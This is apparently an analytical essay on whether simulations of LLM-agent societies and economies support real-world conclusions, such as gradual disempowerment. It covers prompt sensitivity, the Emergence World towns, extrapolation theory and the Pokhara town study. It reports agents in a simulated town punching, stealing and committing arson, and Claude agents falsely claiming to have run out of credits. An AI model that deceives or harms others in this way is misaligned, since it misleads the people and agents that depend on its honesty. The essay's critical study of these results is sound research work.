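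Even the details that mattered differed between the two papers. In the May paper, GPT-5.2's echo chamber became stronger when each agent saw ten posts instead of five, but it didn't change significantly when more agents were active in each round. In the October paper, the number of active agents mattered and the number of posts did not. The May analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number, so the effect of the extra posts may have been due to chance.

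Ye and colleagues conclude that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it, and they sort claims into three levels:

- **Exploratory claims** suggest a hypothesis or illustrate a possibility. Researchers should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model.
- **Mechanism claims** should survive changes to the agents' descriptions, their memory, the rules of interaction, the environment and the way researchers measure the outcome.
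- **Policy claims** predict what an intervention would do, and they need the most demanding audit.

An existence proof belongs at the exploratory level. It needs only one genuine run, but the extra checks help describe the conditions correctly. For example, GPT-5.2 agents can turn on each other in this game, but they mostly did so when their persona was a bulleted list.

Before seeing the results in this audit, researchers state their claim, choose what to vary and decide how much the result must change to refute the claim. They also decide which variations represent real social differences. They narrow the claim if the result changes with one of these differences, such as the structure of the network, but report the result as sensitive to implementation if it changes with the layout of a prompt.

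One objection is that varying everything on every model would be too expensive. Ye and colleagues agree, and they ask researchers to test whatever is most likely to undermine their own claims and to report what they left untested. Another objection is that every empirical method is sensitive to something. Ye and colleagues reply that other fields have developed routine checks for their own sensitivities, and this field needs to do the same. Their experiments covered only two settings and used models older than those in the September audit. Newer models may be less sensitive, but researchers should check this before assuming it.

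### Five towns, one published run each

These problems affect a result that reached the press in May 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of a simulated town built by the company Emergence AI. Each town had the same rules and ten agents in the same roles, and was meant to run for 15 days. Agents needed energy to live and had to spend credits to restore it. They could vote on proposals at the town hall. They could also punch each other, steal credits and burn down buildings, all of which were illegal. In four of the towns, every agent ran on the same model, with a different model for each town. The fifth town used a mixture of those four models.

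The results reached a wider public through a *Fortune* article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026). The headline also reported that Grok had committed 180 crimes and gone extinct within four days. The table combines the article's crime counts for the four single-model towns with figures from the paper. The last column counts the times an agent told others it had run out of credits when the town's records show it had not.

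| Town | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Government | Confirmed false pleas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Moderate activity, real disagreement | 3 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | 237 | Most active, close to deadlock | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | Few proposals before extinction | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | No votes | 0 |

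The article doesn't give the number of runs behind these results. Akkil and colleagues write that they ran each town "several times", without giving an exact number, and they report one representative run for each. They say that the general character of each town stayed the same across runs while the numbers varied, and that the study does not rank the models.

The runs still show that a town of Grok 4.1 Fast agents can die out within days under these rules, and that a town of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents can go 15 days without a punch, a theft or a fire. The choice of model also seems likely to make a large difference here, since 0 and 683 crimes are far apart and the pattern reportedly recurred. But readers can't check that it recurred, because the published logs cover only the representative runs.

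How often a Grok town would die out is much less certain. If "several" means three and all three died out, the true rate could still be as low as 37 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. Based on the published run alone, it could be as low as 5 percent. The crime counts could also be quite different in another run.

The results don't support the claim that Claude was the safest. One published run per town is too few to rank the models, and the order also depends on what counts as safe. Claude's agents committed no crimes but told the most confirmed lies about their credits. That count is also unreliable, since an agent that sends the same false plea to five others adds five to the total. The results also don't apply to Claude or Grok in general, because Emergence AI picked cheaper versions of the models to keep costs down, and the Grok version had its step-by-step reasoning switched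 off.

The prompts also contributed to the violence. Agents need influence as well as energy, and the instructions list punching and intimidation among the ways to restore influence, though they also describe physical violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's instructions include "manufacture productive conflict" and "Complacency is the enemy". In the Grok town, the violence began when the intelligence specialist punched the conflict mediator. The mediator seemed to be following its instructions when it hit back at once with the words "punch the complacency out!"

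Claude's conflict mediator had the same description and hit nobody, so the prompts can't be the whole explanation. The towns show how four models respond to one set of prompts. Because models react so differently to a change of layout, a calmer job description might reduce crime in one town but not in another, and change how the towns rank.

The mixed town produced the finding most relevant to gradual disempowerment. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no crimes in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues infer that an agent's good behaviour depends partly on the agents around it. If so, testing models one at a time would miss some of the danger.

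There is little evidence for this, however. Kade's lapse was three acts in one run. Grok agents changed more, breaking the rules in 4.6 percent of their actions in a town of their own and 0.4 percent in the mixed town. But only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, and the conflict mediator was not one of them, so the difference may reflect their roles as well as their neighbours. Comparing the same roles across many runs would separate the two effects.

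### What still applies when the agents represent only themselves

People who build these simulations can fairly object that much of this criticism is about using agents as stand-ins for people. *The PIMMUR Principles* itself exempts studies that only examine how a group of machines behaves. Emergence World is largely such a study, and so is Anthropic's experiment with price-matching sellers.

For direct use, Realism in the auditors' sense does not apply, and neither does most of Profile. If a company would deploy a thousand identical copies of one model, a simulation that does the same is accurate, and giving each copy a life story would make it less accurate. Some steering is also legitimate, such as telling a sales agent to maximise profit, because a real owner would give that instruction.

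Interaction and Memory still matter, but the simulation should now be compared with a system that someone might deploy. If the deployed agents will keep records for months, the simulated agents need a comparable memory. Minimal Control still rules out instructions that no owner would give, and few firms would want an agent instructed to create conflict. Unawareness also matters, because a model that recognises a pricing game from a textbook may play the textbook answer, and one that treats the situation as unreal may behave differently again.

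The tests that Ye and colleagues propose apply fully to direct use, but their results mean something different there. In proxy use, a 75-point swing caused by bullet points is an error, because nobody expects people to become less cooperative when someone reformats their job description. In direct use, the swing is part of how the agents behave. Firms will write their own prompts, some in prose and some in lists, so the useful result is the range of outcomes across the prompts they might plausibly write. A study with one prompt can't measure that range.

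In a simulation of gradual disempowerment, all six principles would still apply to the agents that play workers and voters.

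## What must be known before a result is carried over to the real world?

Suppose Anthropic's AI sellers match each other's prices whatever the layout of their prompts, on every random seed and under every reasonable change to the rules. Price-matching would then be a robust result about the game, but someone who runs an online marketplace would still want to know whether the same agents would match prices there.

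*Experimental Localism and External Validity* (Guala, 2003) explains the distinction experimenters draw between internal and external validity. A result has internal validity if the researcher has correctly identified what caused the outcome in the experiment. It has external validity if the same cause produces that outcome in other settings of interest. Extrapolation is the inference from the experiment to one of those other settings.

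Some economists study markets by having students trade in a laboratory, and economists have argued for decades about whether the results apply to real markets. Smith (1980), in *Relevance of Laboratory Experiments to Testing Resource Allocation Theory*, defends the practice with a principle he calls parallelism. He proposes that findings about people and markets in the laboratory also apply outside it, as long as the other relevant conditions are similar. He compares this to the assumption that the same physical laws hold everywhere, which astronomers needed in order to apply laboratory physics to the stars.

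Smith has two replies to critics who call an experiment unrealistic. He asks whether the theory under test includes the missing feature, because if it doesn't, the complaint applies as much to the theory as to the experiment. He also asks for field data suggesting that people behave differently outside the laboratory, and without such data he considers the criticism "pure speculation". But he also says experimenters should look for field tests, since only observation can show whether a pattern holds across environments.

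The demand for field data is reasonable for student traders, who come from the economy that Smith wanted to understand. It works badly for an economy run largely by AI, because no such economy exists and so neither critics nor supporters can produce field data. Parallelism also requires "similar" conditions, and the hard part is still working out which conditions matter.

Guala argues that researchers should name a specific target and ask which differences between it and the experiment would lead to a wrong conclusion, because a general worry that a result may not hold "in the real world" is impossible to investigate. He cites a 1986 experiment in which John Kagel and Dan Levin investigated whether an alleged market failure in auctions of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico was real. They reproduced it in the laboratory with the same auction rules, similar uncertainty about what each lease was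 worth, and professional executives as bidders. Economists can also change the world to fit the laboratory, as they did when they designed auctions for mobile phone licences and tested them at Caltech before governments used them.

The second route suits AI agents unusually well. An online marketplace is software, so a company could simulate one and then open it to real customers with the same rules and listings. But nobody can rebuild a national economy or a government to match a simulation, and those are the targets that matter most for gradual disempowerment.

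### The extrapolator's circle

People use a model because the target is hard to study directly. Before they rely on the model, they need to know that it works like the target in the ways that matter. But if they knew that much about the target, they might already know what they hoped to learn from the model. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle in his book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*.

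Suppose that in a simulation, firms that replace workers with AI undercut the rest, and people's share of income falls as a result. A researcher could show that the real economy works the same way by showing that real firms gain a price advantage when they replace workers with AI, and that this advantage lowers people's share of income. But that evidence would establish the result by itself, so the researcher would no longer need the simulation.

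One way around this is to assume that results carry over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out that, oddly, this assumption makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the model or the target.

Steel's own solution is comparative process tracing. The researcher works out the process in the model step by step, identifies the stages at which the target is most likely to differ, and compares the two there. The best stages to compare are late ones through which any effect has to pass. If the effect reaches such a stage in the target, differences at earlier stages didn't stop it, so the researcher doesn't have to examine those stages one by one.

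His main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so researchers needed to know which animal was the better guide to people. People exposed to aflatoxin did have more liver cancer, but many of them also had hepatitis B, which causes liver cancer too, and it would have been unethical to poison volunteers. Researchers instead compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase was similar in all of them. In the second, mice detoxified the poison extremely effectively, while rats and humans did not. Human cells in a dish also developed the same kind of mutation as the livers of exposed rats. Researchers could conclude from this evidence that the rat was the better model without observing the whole process in a living person.

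Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, analogy and comparative process tracing*, sees this as a more detailed version of reasoning by analogy and thinks extrapolation may sometimes work without it. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, raises an objection that is more damaging here. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed cancer, so the question was what had caused it. But policymakers usually want to predict the effect of something that nobody has yet tried in the target.

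Khosrowi's example is a programme that reduces malaria in one region by giving away bed nets. It works only if people hang the nets over their beds, and in some places people use them for fishing. In a region where nobody has handed out nets, existing statistics can't show what people would do with them. A researcher could find out by handing some out there, but that would be running the experiment in the new region instead of extrapolating to it.

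Most of what gradual disempowerment predicts cannot yet be checked against real data. Its late stages, where comparing a simulation with reality would be most informative, haven't happened yet. Researchers can study some early stages by observing what happens to prices and staff at firms that already use AI.

Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the process separately and asking people who know the target. Researchers could try the nets on local mosquitoes and ask residents what they would do with a free one. Similarly, someone studying AI sellers could ask a competition regulator how it would respond if sellers charged identical prices without exchanging messages. Such answers can't show how large an effect would be, and people often misjudge or misreport what they would do. But the answers may still show that a stage of the simulated process has no counterpart in reality.

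### A cause needs help

The bed nets failed where people didn't hang them up. Rol and Cartwright (2012) argue in *Warranting the use of causal claims* that almost every policy depends on conditions like people hanging up the nets, which they call helping factors and Cartwright elsewhere calls support factors. A policy that worked in one place will work in another only if the right factors are there too.

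They describe a World Bank programme against child malnutrition in Bangladesh, modelled on a project in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. The programme taught mothers about nutrition and provided extra food, but the results were disappointing. In the Bangladeshi families, the mother-in-law usually decided how to share out the food, so the programme had been teaching the wrong person. Counselling mothers was too specific a description of what had worked in Tamil Nadu, and a programme that counselled whoever shared out the food might have worked in both places.

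Differences in support factors can reverse an effect as well as weaken it. Some causes help in some circumstances and harm in others, so the average effect can change direction when the mix of circumstances changes. For this reason, Rol and Cartwright don't expect even the direction of an effect to carry over routinely. *Knowing what we are talking about* (2013) argues that a result from "there" counts as evidence for "here" only if there is also evidence that the policy can play the same causal role in both places and that a complete set of support factors is present for at least some people here.

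Support factors are easy to miss in a simulation because its builders wrote them all into the software, often without thinking of them as causes. AI sellers can match prices to the penny only if they can see each other's prices. They can keep those prices high only if no newcomer undercuts them and shoppers don't leave. The builders set these conditions when they write the simulation's rules, but other people decide them in a real market.

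How widely a result might apply also depends on how it is described. "Claude agents match prices" is about one company's product, while "sellers who can see and answer each other's prices immediately have little reason to undercut" might apply to many models, and to people. The broader description needs more evidence, because the original experiment tested only one instance of it.

### Adjusting for a different mix of circumstances

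If researchers know which circumstances alter an effect, and how common each one is in the target, they can sometimes correct for the difference. Pearl and Bareinboim (2015), in *External Validity*, work out when this is possible. They call a result transportable if researchers can combine experiments in one population with mere observation of another to obtain the effect in the second. In the simplest case, they use this transport formula:

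```
P*(y | do(x)) = Σz P(y | do(x), z) × P*(z)
```

Here is what each part means, with price-fixing as the example:

- **x** is the change under study, such as AI agents taking over the setting of prices.
- **do(x)** means that somebody makes this change deliberately. Markets where it happened by itself may differ in other ways too.
- **y** is the outcome, here that sellers in a market fix prices.
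- **z** is a circumstance that alters the effect and is more common in one place than in the other, here whether an authority enforces competition law.
- **P** is a probability in the simulation, and **P\*** is a probability in the real world. The vertical bar means "given".
- **P(y | do(x), z)** is therefore how often sellers fix prices in simulated markets of kind z after AI agents take over.
- **P\*(z)** is the share of real markets that are of kind z.
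- **Σz** means adding up the results for every kind of market.

The left-hand side is the probability of price-fixing in the real world if AI agents took over there, which is what the researcher wants to know. An effect is this probability minus the probability without that change. Both probabilities are averaged with the same weights, so effects are too.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that AI sellers raise the rate of price-fixing by 40 percentage points in markets without enforcement and by 5 points in markets with it.

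| Kind of market | Effect of AI sellers | Share of simulated markets | Share of real markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 40 points | 90% | 20% |
| Enforcement | 5 points | 10% | 80% |
| **Average effect** | | **36.5 points** | **12 points** |

The simulated average is 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 5 = 36.5 points, and the real one is 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 5 = 12. The simulation is right about both kinds of market but has them in different proportions from the real world, so a researcher who reported its average as a forecast would overestimate the real one by a factor of about three.

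Now suppose that the simulation has no enforcement at all. The researcher finds an effect of 40 points and knows that 20 percent of real markets resemble the simulated ones, which contributes 8 points to the real average. The other 80 percent need a number that the simulation can't supply. A thousand more runs would pin down the 40 more precisely and add nothing about the missing term. Statisticians call the requirement that every relevant circumstance occurs in the study positivity, and it recurs among the conditions for the methods listed in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*

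Outside knowledge can narrow the gap. If AI sellers never make price-fixing rarer, the real effect is between 8 and 88 points. If enforcement also never makes their effect worse, the upper limit falls to 40. Both assumptions are plausible, but they come from what people know about sellers and regulators, not from the runs.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that AI sellers have the same effect in a real market with enforcement as in a simulated one. Khosrowi distinguishes three ways populations can differ. A circumstance may be more common in one of them, it may have a stronger or weaker influence there, or the causal process itself may be different. Reweighting corrects only for the first kind of difference. If the simulated regulator inspects every listing every night and the real one takes years to bring a case, 5 points is the wrong number, however carefully the researcher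 weights it. Finding out whether enforcement works equally well in both markets raises the problem of the extrapolator's circle again.

The weights can also be wrong if the change under study affects z, a case *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) treats separately. If AI sellers grew rich enough to lobby for weaker enforcement, today's 80 percent would be out of date, and the right weight would be the share of markets with enforcement after the lobbying.

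Steel discusses an extreme version of this problem, in which a change alters the system that researchers used to predict its effects. His example, which Trott quotes, comes from the anthropologist James Scott. A government irrigation project in a Malaysian village let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first this helped almost everyone, including the poor villagers who lived on wages. But growing two crops required quick harvesting, and landowners found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire people. Wages suffered, and so did the feasts, harvest bonuses and lenient tenancies that wealthy farmers had offered to secure workers. Someone who studied the village during the first good harvests would have concluded, correctly at the time, that more rice improved labourers' lives.

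This is close to gradual disempowerment on the scale of a village, because the labourers lost leverage when landowners stopped needing them. A simulation could not produce this outcome if its rules assumed that wealthy agents would keep needing workers.

The formula is still useful because it lets researchers work out which quantities to take from the simulation and which to measure in the world. If any of these is missing, they have a reason not to carry the result over. With Pearl and Bareinboim's procedures, they can even establish whether a correction is possible before anyone collects data. But they first have to draw a diagram of how the two populations differ, and nobody yet knows enough about an economy full of AI agents to draw it with confidence.

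### Does it help that the agents are the real thing?

Supporters of applying these results directly can object that rats and students are poor comparisons, because a rat is a substitute for a person, while the AI agent in a pricing game may be the same system that a company will use.

In a long-running debate in the philosophy of science, Morgan (2005) argues in *Experiments versus models* that experiments support stronger conclusions than mathematical models because experiments are "made of the same stuff as the real world". An economist who puts people in a laboratory market studies actual human behaviour, even if the setting is artificial, while one who solves equations does not. Morgan says this shared material makes inference to the world "possible if not easy".

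In a toy society of AI agents, the agents are real, but the customers, banks and laws around them are models written in code. A simulated market of AI sellers is therefore an experiment on the sellers and a model of everything else.

When a simulation uses the same AI models that companies deploy, and is meant to study those models rather than people, nobody has to show that the agents behave like people. That requirement is the main weakness of simulations that use agents as stand-ins for people. If a company deploys the same model with the same instructions, tools and memory, and it sees the same listings, its responses should follow the same pattern. A simulation that shows such a system can behave in a certain way therefore shows that a real product can too.

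A second advantage, according to Morgan, is that real subjects can surprise an experimenter by behaving in ways existing theory can't explain. In 1948 the economist Edward Chamberlin had students trade in a classroom market and found lower prices and more sales than theory predicted, which led him to doubt that markets tend towards equilibrium. He could discover this only because his rules let the students agree on their own prices. Morgan warns against rules so tight that subjects can do only what the designer expects. The warning applies to AI agents too, since an agent limited to a fixed list of actions can't discover a tactic outside that list.

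Other philosophers doubt that shared material matters so much. Parker (2009), in *Does matter really matter?*, argues that computer simulations are themselves material experiments, and she disputes several of the advantages claimed for shared material. Winsberg (2009), in *A tale of two methods*, holds that experiments differ from simulations in the background knowledge that researchers use to argue that their results apply elsewhere.

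*Experiments, simulations, and epistemic privilege* (Parke, 2014) discusses two inferences drawn from the same experiment. Since 1988, the biologist Richard Lenski's group has kept twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* evolving in flasks. After 10,000 generations, three of the populations were mutating about a hundred times faster than before. Researchers inferred that the same mechanism might operate in wild *E. coli* and the related *Salmonella*, and the shared biology supports that inference. Cell size in the flasks had also stayed level for hundreds of generations and then jumped. Other researchers suggested that similar bursts in the fossil record might also result from rare beneficial mutations sweeping through a population. This second inference depends little on the subjects being bacteria, but it does depend on whether ancient populations lived under similar conditions, such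 as a constant environment.

The same distinction applies to AI agents. Using a pricing game to predict how the same model will set prices in a similar online shop is like reasoning from *E. coli* to *E. coli*. Using it to predict what will happen to people's share of national income is more like reasoning from *E. coli* in flasks to fossils. That share depends on labour markets, taxes and elections, and using the right model in the game does not make those realistic. Guala makes the same point about human subjects. Experimenters can recruit people who represent the target population perfectly, but often "it is the environment and the treatment that worry us the most".

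Using the same AI model in a simulation and in the real world supports some conclusions, but only for a short time. People have changed little since Chamberlin ran his market experiment with students in 1948, whereas AI companies replace their models within months. This could matter a great deal, since GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 reacted so differently to the same change of prompt layout. Once a company switches to a new model, the old experiment describes a system that is no longer in use, and applying its results to the new model needs separate justification.

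Munger's *Knowledge Decays* calls the general problem temporal validity. Social scientists always want to know about a setting in the future, so their knowledge is never complete. Researchers can respond by repeating an experiment on every new model, or by looking for results that hold across many models. Both responses are sensible, but a result about many models is a claim about AI agents in general, and it lacks the special support that comes from testing the exact system in use. Gradual disempowerment would probably take years, so most of the agents involved don't exist yet.

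### Simulated passes in a real house

*SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often software that controls smart-home devices succeeds in simulation but fails in deployment. Smart-home control is a favourable case for extrapolation because the task is simple and anyone can check whether a light is on. The researchers ran the same commands in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lamps. All 240 trials in the main set passed in the simulator, but whether they also passed in the real home depended on what the researchers checked and when.

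| What the researchers checked in the real home | Simulator passes that failed |
|---|---|
| Whether the system reported the change as complete when the command returned | 240 of 240 |
| Whether the reported state was right after a set delay, often a fraction of a second | 20 of 240 |
| Whether the camera saw the change after that delay | 42 of 240 |
| Whether the light had changed once everything had settled | 0 of 240 |

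The camera caught only harmless failures, in which lamps were still lit a moment after the command to switch them off. But the same simulator's failure rate in the same trials was 0, 8, 18 or 100 percent, depending on how success was defined. Simply calling the simulation "accurate" would have hidden this variation.

In a later set of 96 trials, a door sensor switched a lamp. This time, the passes came from tests that connected the home's real control software to virtual devices. Even so, 31 passes failed when checked by camera, and 41 failed when checked by reported state. Again, none failed once the lamp had settled.

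At two other sites, an office and a second home, none of the passes failed on reported or settled state. The cameras there couldn't time events within a second, so they provide no evidence about brief failures. Zhan and colleagues attribute the better record to the relays at these sites, which update their reported state only after the device confirms the change, leaving no gap in which the report can be wrong. This confirmation step is a support factor in Cartwright's sense, and the simulator didn't represent it.

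Checking against a second simulator did not help. The two simulators agreed wherever both produced a result, including in the trials that failed in the real home. The same can happen with small simulated societies, because two simulations can agree simply by leaving out the same things.

The experiment also shows how much results can change when the model is switched. One agent carried out the planned actions in only 52 to 88 percent of simulated trials. After the researchers switched it to a different company's model, it did so in 100 percent. They changed the software serving the model at the same time, so they can't say which change was responsible. Their rule is that a measured failure rate applies only to the exact conditions that produced it, and must be measured again if any of them changes.

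Zhan and colleagues found a partial escape from the extrapolator's circle. They used trials on some parts of a home to predict failures in a part they had not physically tested, and in all eleven sessions they did better than a baseline that ignored what kind of success was being checked. But a simpler method, a table of how quickly each device in that home had responded before, beat theirs in seven of the eight sessions under controlled lighting. Both methods relied on measurements from the real home. Measuring a lamp took a camera and some days of trials, but a researcher who simulates a whole economy has no comparable measurements to draw on.

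## What is lost when runs are short and wealth barely accumulates?

In the smart home, the simulator's error rate depended on how long the researchers waited before checking the lamp, which settles in about a second. A simulated economy can take months of simulated time to settle, but most studies stop after a week or two. Regmi and colleagues ran one copy of their Pokhara town for half a simulated year, and some of their findings changed during that time.

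The researchers also kept unusually strict accounts. Money enters and leaves the town only through two recorded accounts, one for tourists and one for the government. In all 91 runs, the change in every agent's balance exactly matched its list of transactions. This lets the researchers follow extra money through the town and see where it stops.

### Where the tourists' money went

The main experiment compared separate towns that differed only in how many tourists arrived. Each run lasted two weeks.

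| | Quiet town | Busy town | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourists arriving per simulated hour | 0.5 | 6 | 12 |
| Business revenue (rupees) | 289,370 | 1,337,007 | 4.62 |
| Businesses that traded, out of 762 | 304 | 458 | 1.50 |
| Revenue per active business (rupees) | 953 | 2,922 | 3.07 |
| Wages paid to agents (rupees) | 260,389 | 267,459 | 1.03 |

The busy town's businesses took in 4.62 times as much money, because 50 percent more businesses were trading and each took in about three times as much. Almost none of this extra money spread through the rest of the town's economy. Total wages were 3 percent higher, which could easily be due to chance, and owners changed only about 0.3 percent of the 3,981 prices on their menus in either town. Residents don't seem to have bought more either, since business revenue excluding tourist spending was about 202,000 rupees in the quiet town and 203,000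 in the busy one.

In a textbook tourist economy, busy employers compete for staff and raise wages, and the staff then spend more at other businesses. Regmi and colleagues conclude that this process fails in their town because firms don't turn higher sales into higher wages. The software explains part of the result. Owners could change prices but did so only about 18 times in a run of some 28,000 commands, and nothing in the rules pushed wages up when sales rose. The researchers suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good. If wages then rose with sales, their conclusion would no longer hold, but they did not test this. The reminder might well work, since a bulleted list was enough to turn GPT-5.2 agents against each other.

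The run lasted only two weeks, which also makes the flat wages less surprising. Few human employers revise pay that soon after a busy spell, so wages in a real town might have stayed flat too.

A similar problem affects the finding that agents spent only 3 to 4 percent of their cash grant, compared with 20 to 50 percent for human households. The agents had only about 13 days to spend it, and the human figures cover longer periods. One of the studies behind those figures, by Johnson, Parker and Souleles, measured what American households spent during the three months in which their 2001 tax rebates arrived. If the agents had gone on spending 3.3 percent every 13 days, they would have spent about 21 percent after three months, just inside the human range. They would still have been slower than those households, many of which had their rebate for only part of the three months. The true share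 may also be zero, because a two-week run is too short to show whether agents hoard money or spend it slowly.

### The same town after 2, 12 and 26 weeks

To see whether rich agents stayed rich, the researchers ranked the agents by wealth at the start and end of each run and calculated the rank correlation between the two orders. The correlation is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

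| Length of run | Number of runs | Rank correlation | Agents who moved to a different fifth | Wealth held by the richest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 57.7% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 54.1% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 51.2% |

A random reshuffle would move 80 percent of agents to a different fifth of the wealth distribution. Someone who stopped the run at two weeks would report that wealth in this town hardly moves between agents, and would miss the slow movement visible by week 26.

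The difference between 2 and 12 weeks is probably real. All four 12-week runs ended with a lower correlation than any of the nine 2-week runs, which would happen by chance once in 715 times if run length had no effect. The 26-week figure comes from a single run, so we don't know how much it would vary from run to run.

The fall in the correlation isn't very informative, though, because agents who earn and spend different amounts will tend to drift from their original wealth ranking. A researcher would want to forecast how fast and how far they drift.

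Suppose someone had only the two-week figure and assumed that the correlation would lose the same proportion every two weeks. After *t* weeks it would be:

```
correlation = 0.964^(t/2)

12 weeks:  0.964^6  = 0.80   (observed: 0.832)
26 weeks:  0.964^13 = 0.62   (observed: 0.752)
```

This calculation is simple arithmetic on the published figures, and Regmi and colleagues don't make it. The forecast gets the direction right and is reasonably accurate at 12 weeks. At 26 weeks, it predicts a fall of 0.38, about 50% larger than the observed fall of 0.25.

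The estimate of timing is worse. At the pace of the first two weeks, 3.6 percent per fortnight, the correlation would fall to one-half after about 38 weeks. But between the 12-week and 26-week figures it fell by only about 1.4 percent per fortnight, and at that pace it wouldn't reach one-half until about week 83. Even that date assumes that the pace stays constant from then on, although it had already slowed.

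A short run can even show inequality rising when it would fall over a longer one. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. In the 26-week run, the town's Gini coefficient rose slightly during the first two weeks, fell sharply to about 0.641 by week 10, and then levelled off near 0.643.

The length of a run should depend on what the researcher wants to see. *EconSimulacra* (Hashimoto, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) simulated 30 households, a pizza restaurant and a shop for nine days, including a three-day discount on pizza. Sales rose with the number of social media posts about pizza, but by less as the posts multiplied, because crowds put people off. Nine days is long enough to see how households respond to a three-day discount, but far too short to show whether repeated discounts would drive the shop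 out of business.

### Changing the model, removing the memory

Regmi and colleagues also kept the town the same but switched the agents' language model from Qwen3.8-27B, used in the main runs, to gpt-oss-20b. Each outcome they compared shifted in the same direction in all nine matched pairs of runs. Median wealth was 23 percent lower, the Gini coefficient was 6 percent higher, and the share of agents who moved to a different fifth rose by 62 percent.

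Some of this may reflect failed commands rather than different economic choices. The second model's economic commands failed more than twice as often, and the software needed several adjustments before that model worked properly. An agent that tries to start a shift and fails will be poorer even though it chose to work.

Removing the agents' memory tools made no detectable difference to wealth or inequality, but this is weak evidence that memory doesn't matter. The study had only six matched pairs, so the statistical test could detect an effect only if all six moved in the same direction. The runs also lasted two weeks, which gave the agents little to remember. An agent that recalls which employer paid badly might be much better off by week 20, but the study included no long run without memory to test this.

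Each run used one model throughout, but a real half-year could easily include a switch to a new one, and the choice of model mattered more than any other factor in this town. Keeping the same model therefore becomes less realistic as a run gets longer, even though the added length makes the run more realistic in another way.

### A falling wage share that says little about workers

Wages made up 90 percent of business revenue in the quiet town, 45 percent in a middle version with two tourists per hour, and 20 percent in the busy town. The study's design doesn't support treating this as evidence of gradual disempowerment, in which an economy grows while its workers get a shrinking share of it. Regmi and colleagues partly encourage that reading when they write that the gains concentrate among owners.

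Total wages were almost the same in all these towns, and they fell as a share of revenue only because revenue rose. Wages were 260,389 out of 289,370 in revenue (90%) in one town and 267,459 out of 1,337,007 (20%) in another. Any town with a fixed wage bill and more tourists would show the same pattern. No employer replaced a worker with a machine. The three percentages come from separate towns, so they aren't stages in the growth of one economy.

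The town's businesses also don't need more workers to serve more customers. A hundred residents can't staff 458 businesses at once, so tourists probably spent money at many businesses where no resident was working. In the real Lakeside, a full hotel needs more cleaners than an empty one, and it may have to offer higher wages if it can't find them.

Workers in the simulation could hardly have organised to demand higher pay. Between 94 and 97 percent of invitations to talk failed, mostly because the software limited how many conversations an agent could be in. All 1,413 attempts to accept an invitation also failed. The agents kept trying even after receiving the same error message thousands of times.

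The owners didn't get richer. The Gini coefficient for agents' wealth, which the study counts as the money in their wallets and bank accounts, was about 0.671 at all three levels of tourism. If capital had gained at labour's expense, some agents should have pulled ahead of the others. The extra money stayed in the businesses' own accounts instead. Some agents own a business, but there are 762 businesses and only 100 agents, so most businesses presumably have no resident owner.

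The official labour share is a different ratio, which FRED's *Nonfinancial Corporations Sector* (2025) defines as the pay that workers in a sector receive divided by the value of the sector's output. Unlike revenue, output excludes what firms pay other firms for supplies. If a café sells meals for 100 rupees, spends 40 on ingredients and pays 30 in wages, wages are 30 percent of its revenue but 50 percent of its output.

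The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the labour share of American businesses outside farming at 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a newer Commerce Department figure, but it measures pay and benefits as a share of the whole economy's income, so the two figures can't be read as one decline. Defining pay also involves guesswork, because nobody can observe how much of a shopkeeper's income is a wage for her own work. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in their sector.

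The Bureau's series peaked at 66.2 percent in late 1960 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*) and has fallen by about 13 percentage points in the 65 years since. In the simulation, changing the number of tourists changed the ratio by 70 points.

Economists disagree about what caused the decline in labour's share of American income. In *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026), two economists at the Boston Fed, part of the US central bank, attribute some of the fall since the pandemic to technology. They find less evidence that firms simply gained market power, though technology may have given them some. The Boston Fed's *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains* lists other possible causes of the longer decline, including globalisation and workers' weaker bargaining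 position.

In *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, written for the New York Fed, Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) found that the recent fall in the labor share resembles earlier periods in its response to the business cycle and in the contribution of shifts between parts of the economy. That gives little support to the idea that AI has already started a different kind of decline. Roytburg (2026), in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist of the consultancy EY-Parthenon, also thinks the surprising productivity gains so far predate AI.

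Unlike all these economists, Regmi and colleagues know why their ratio fell, because they changed only one thing. But that change is not one of the suspected causes of the American decline.

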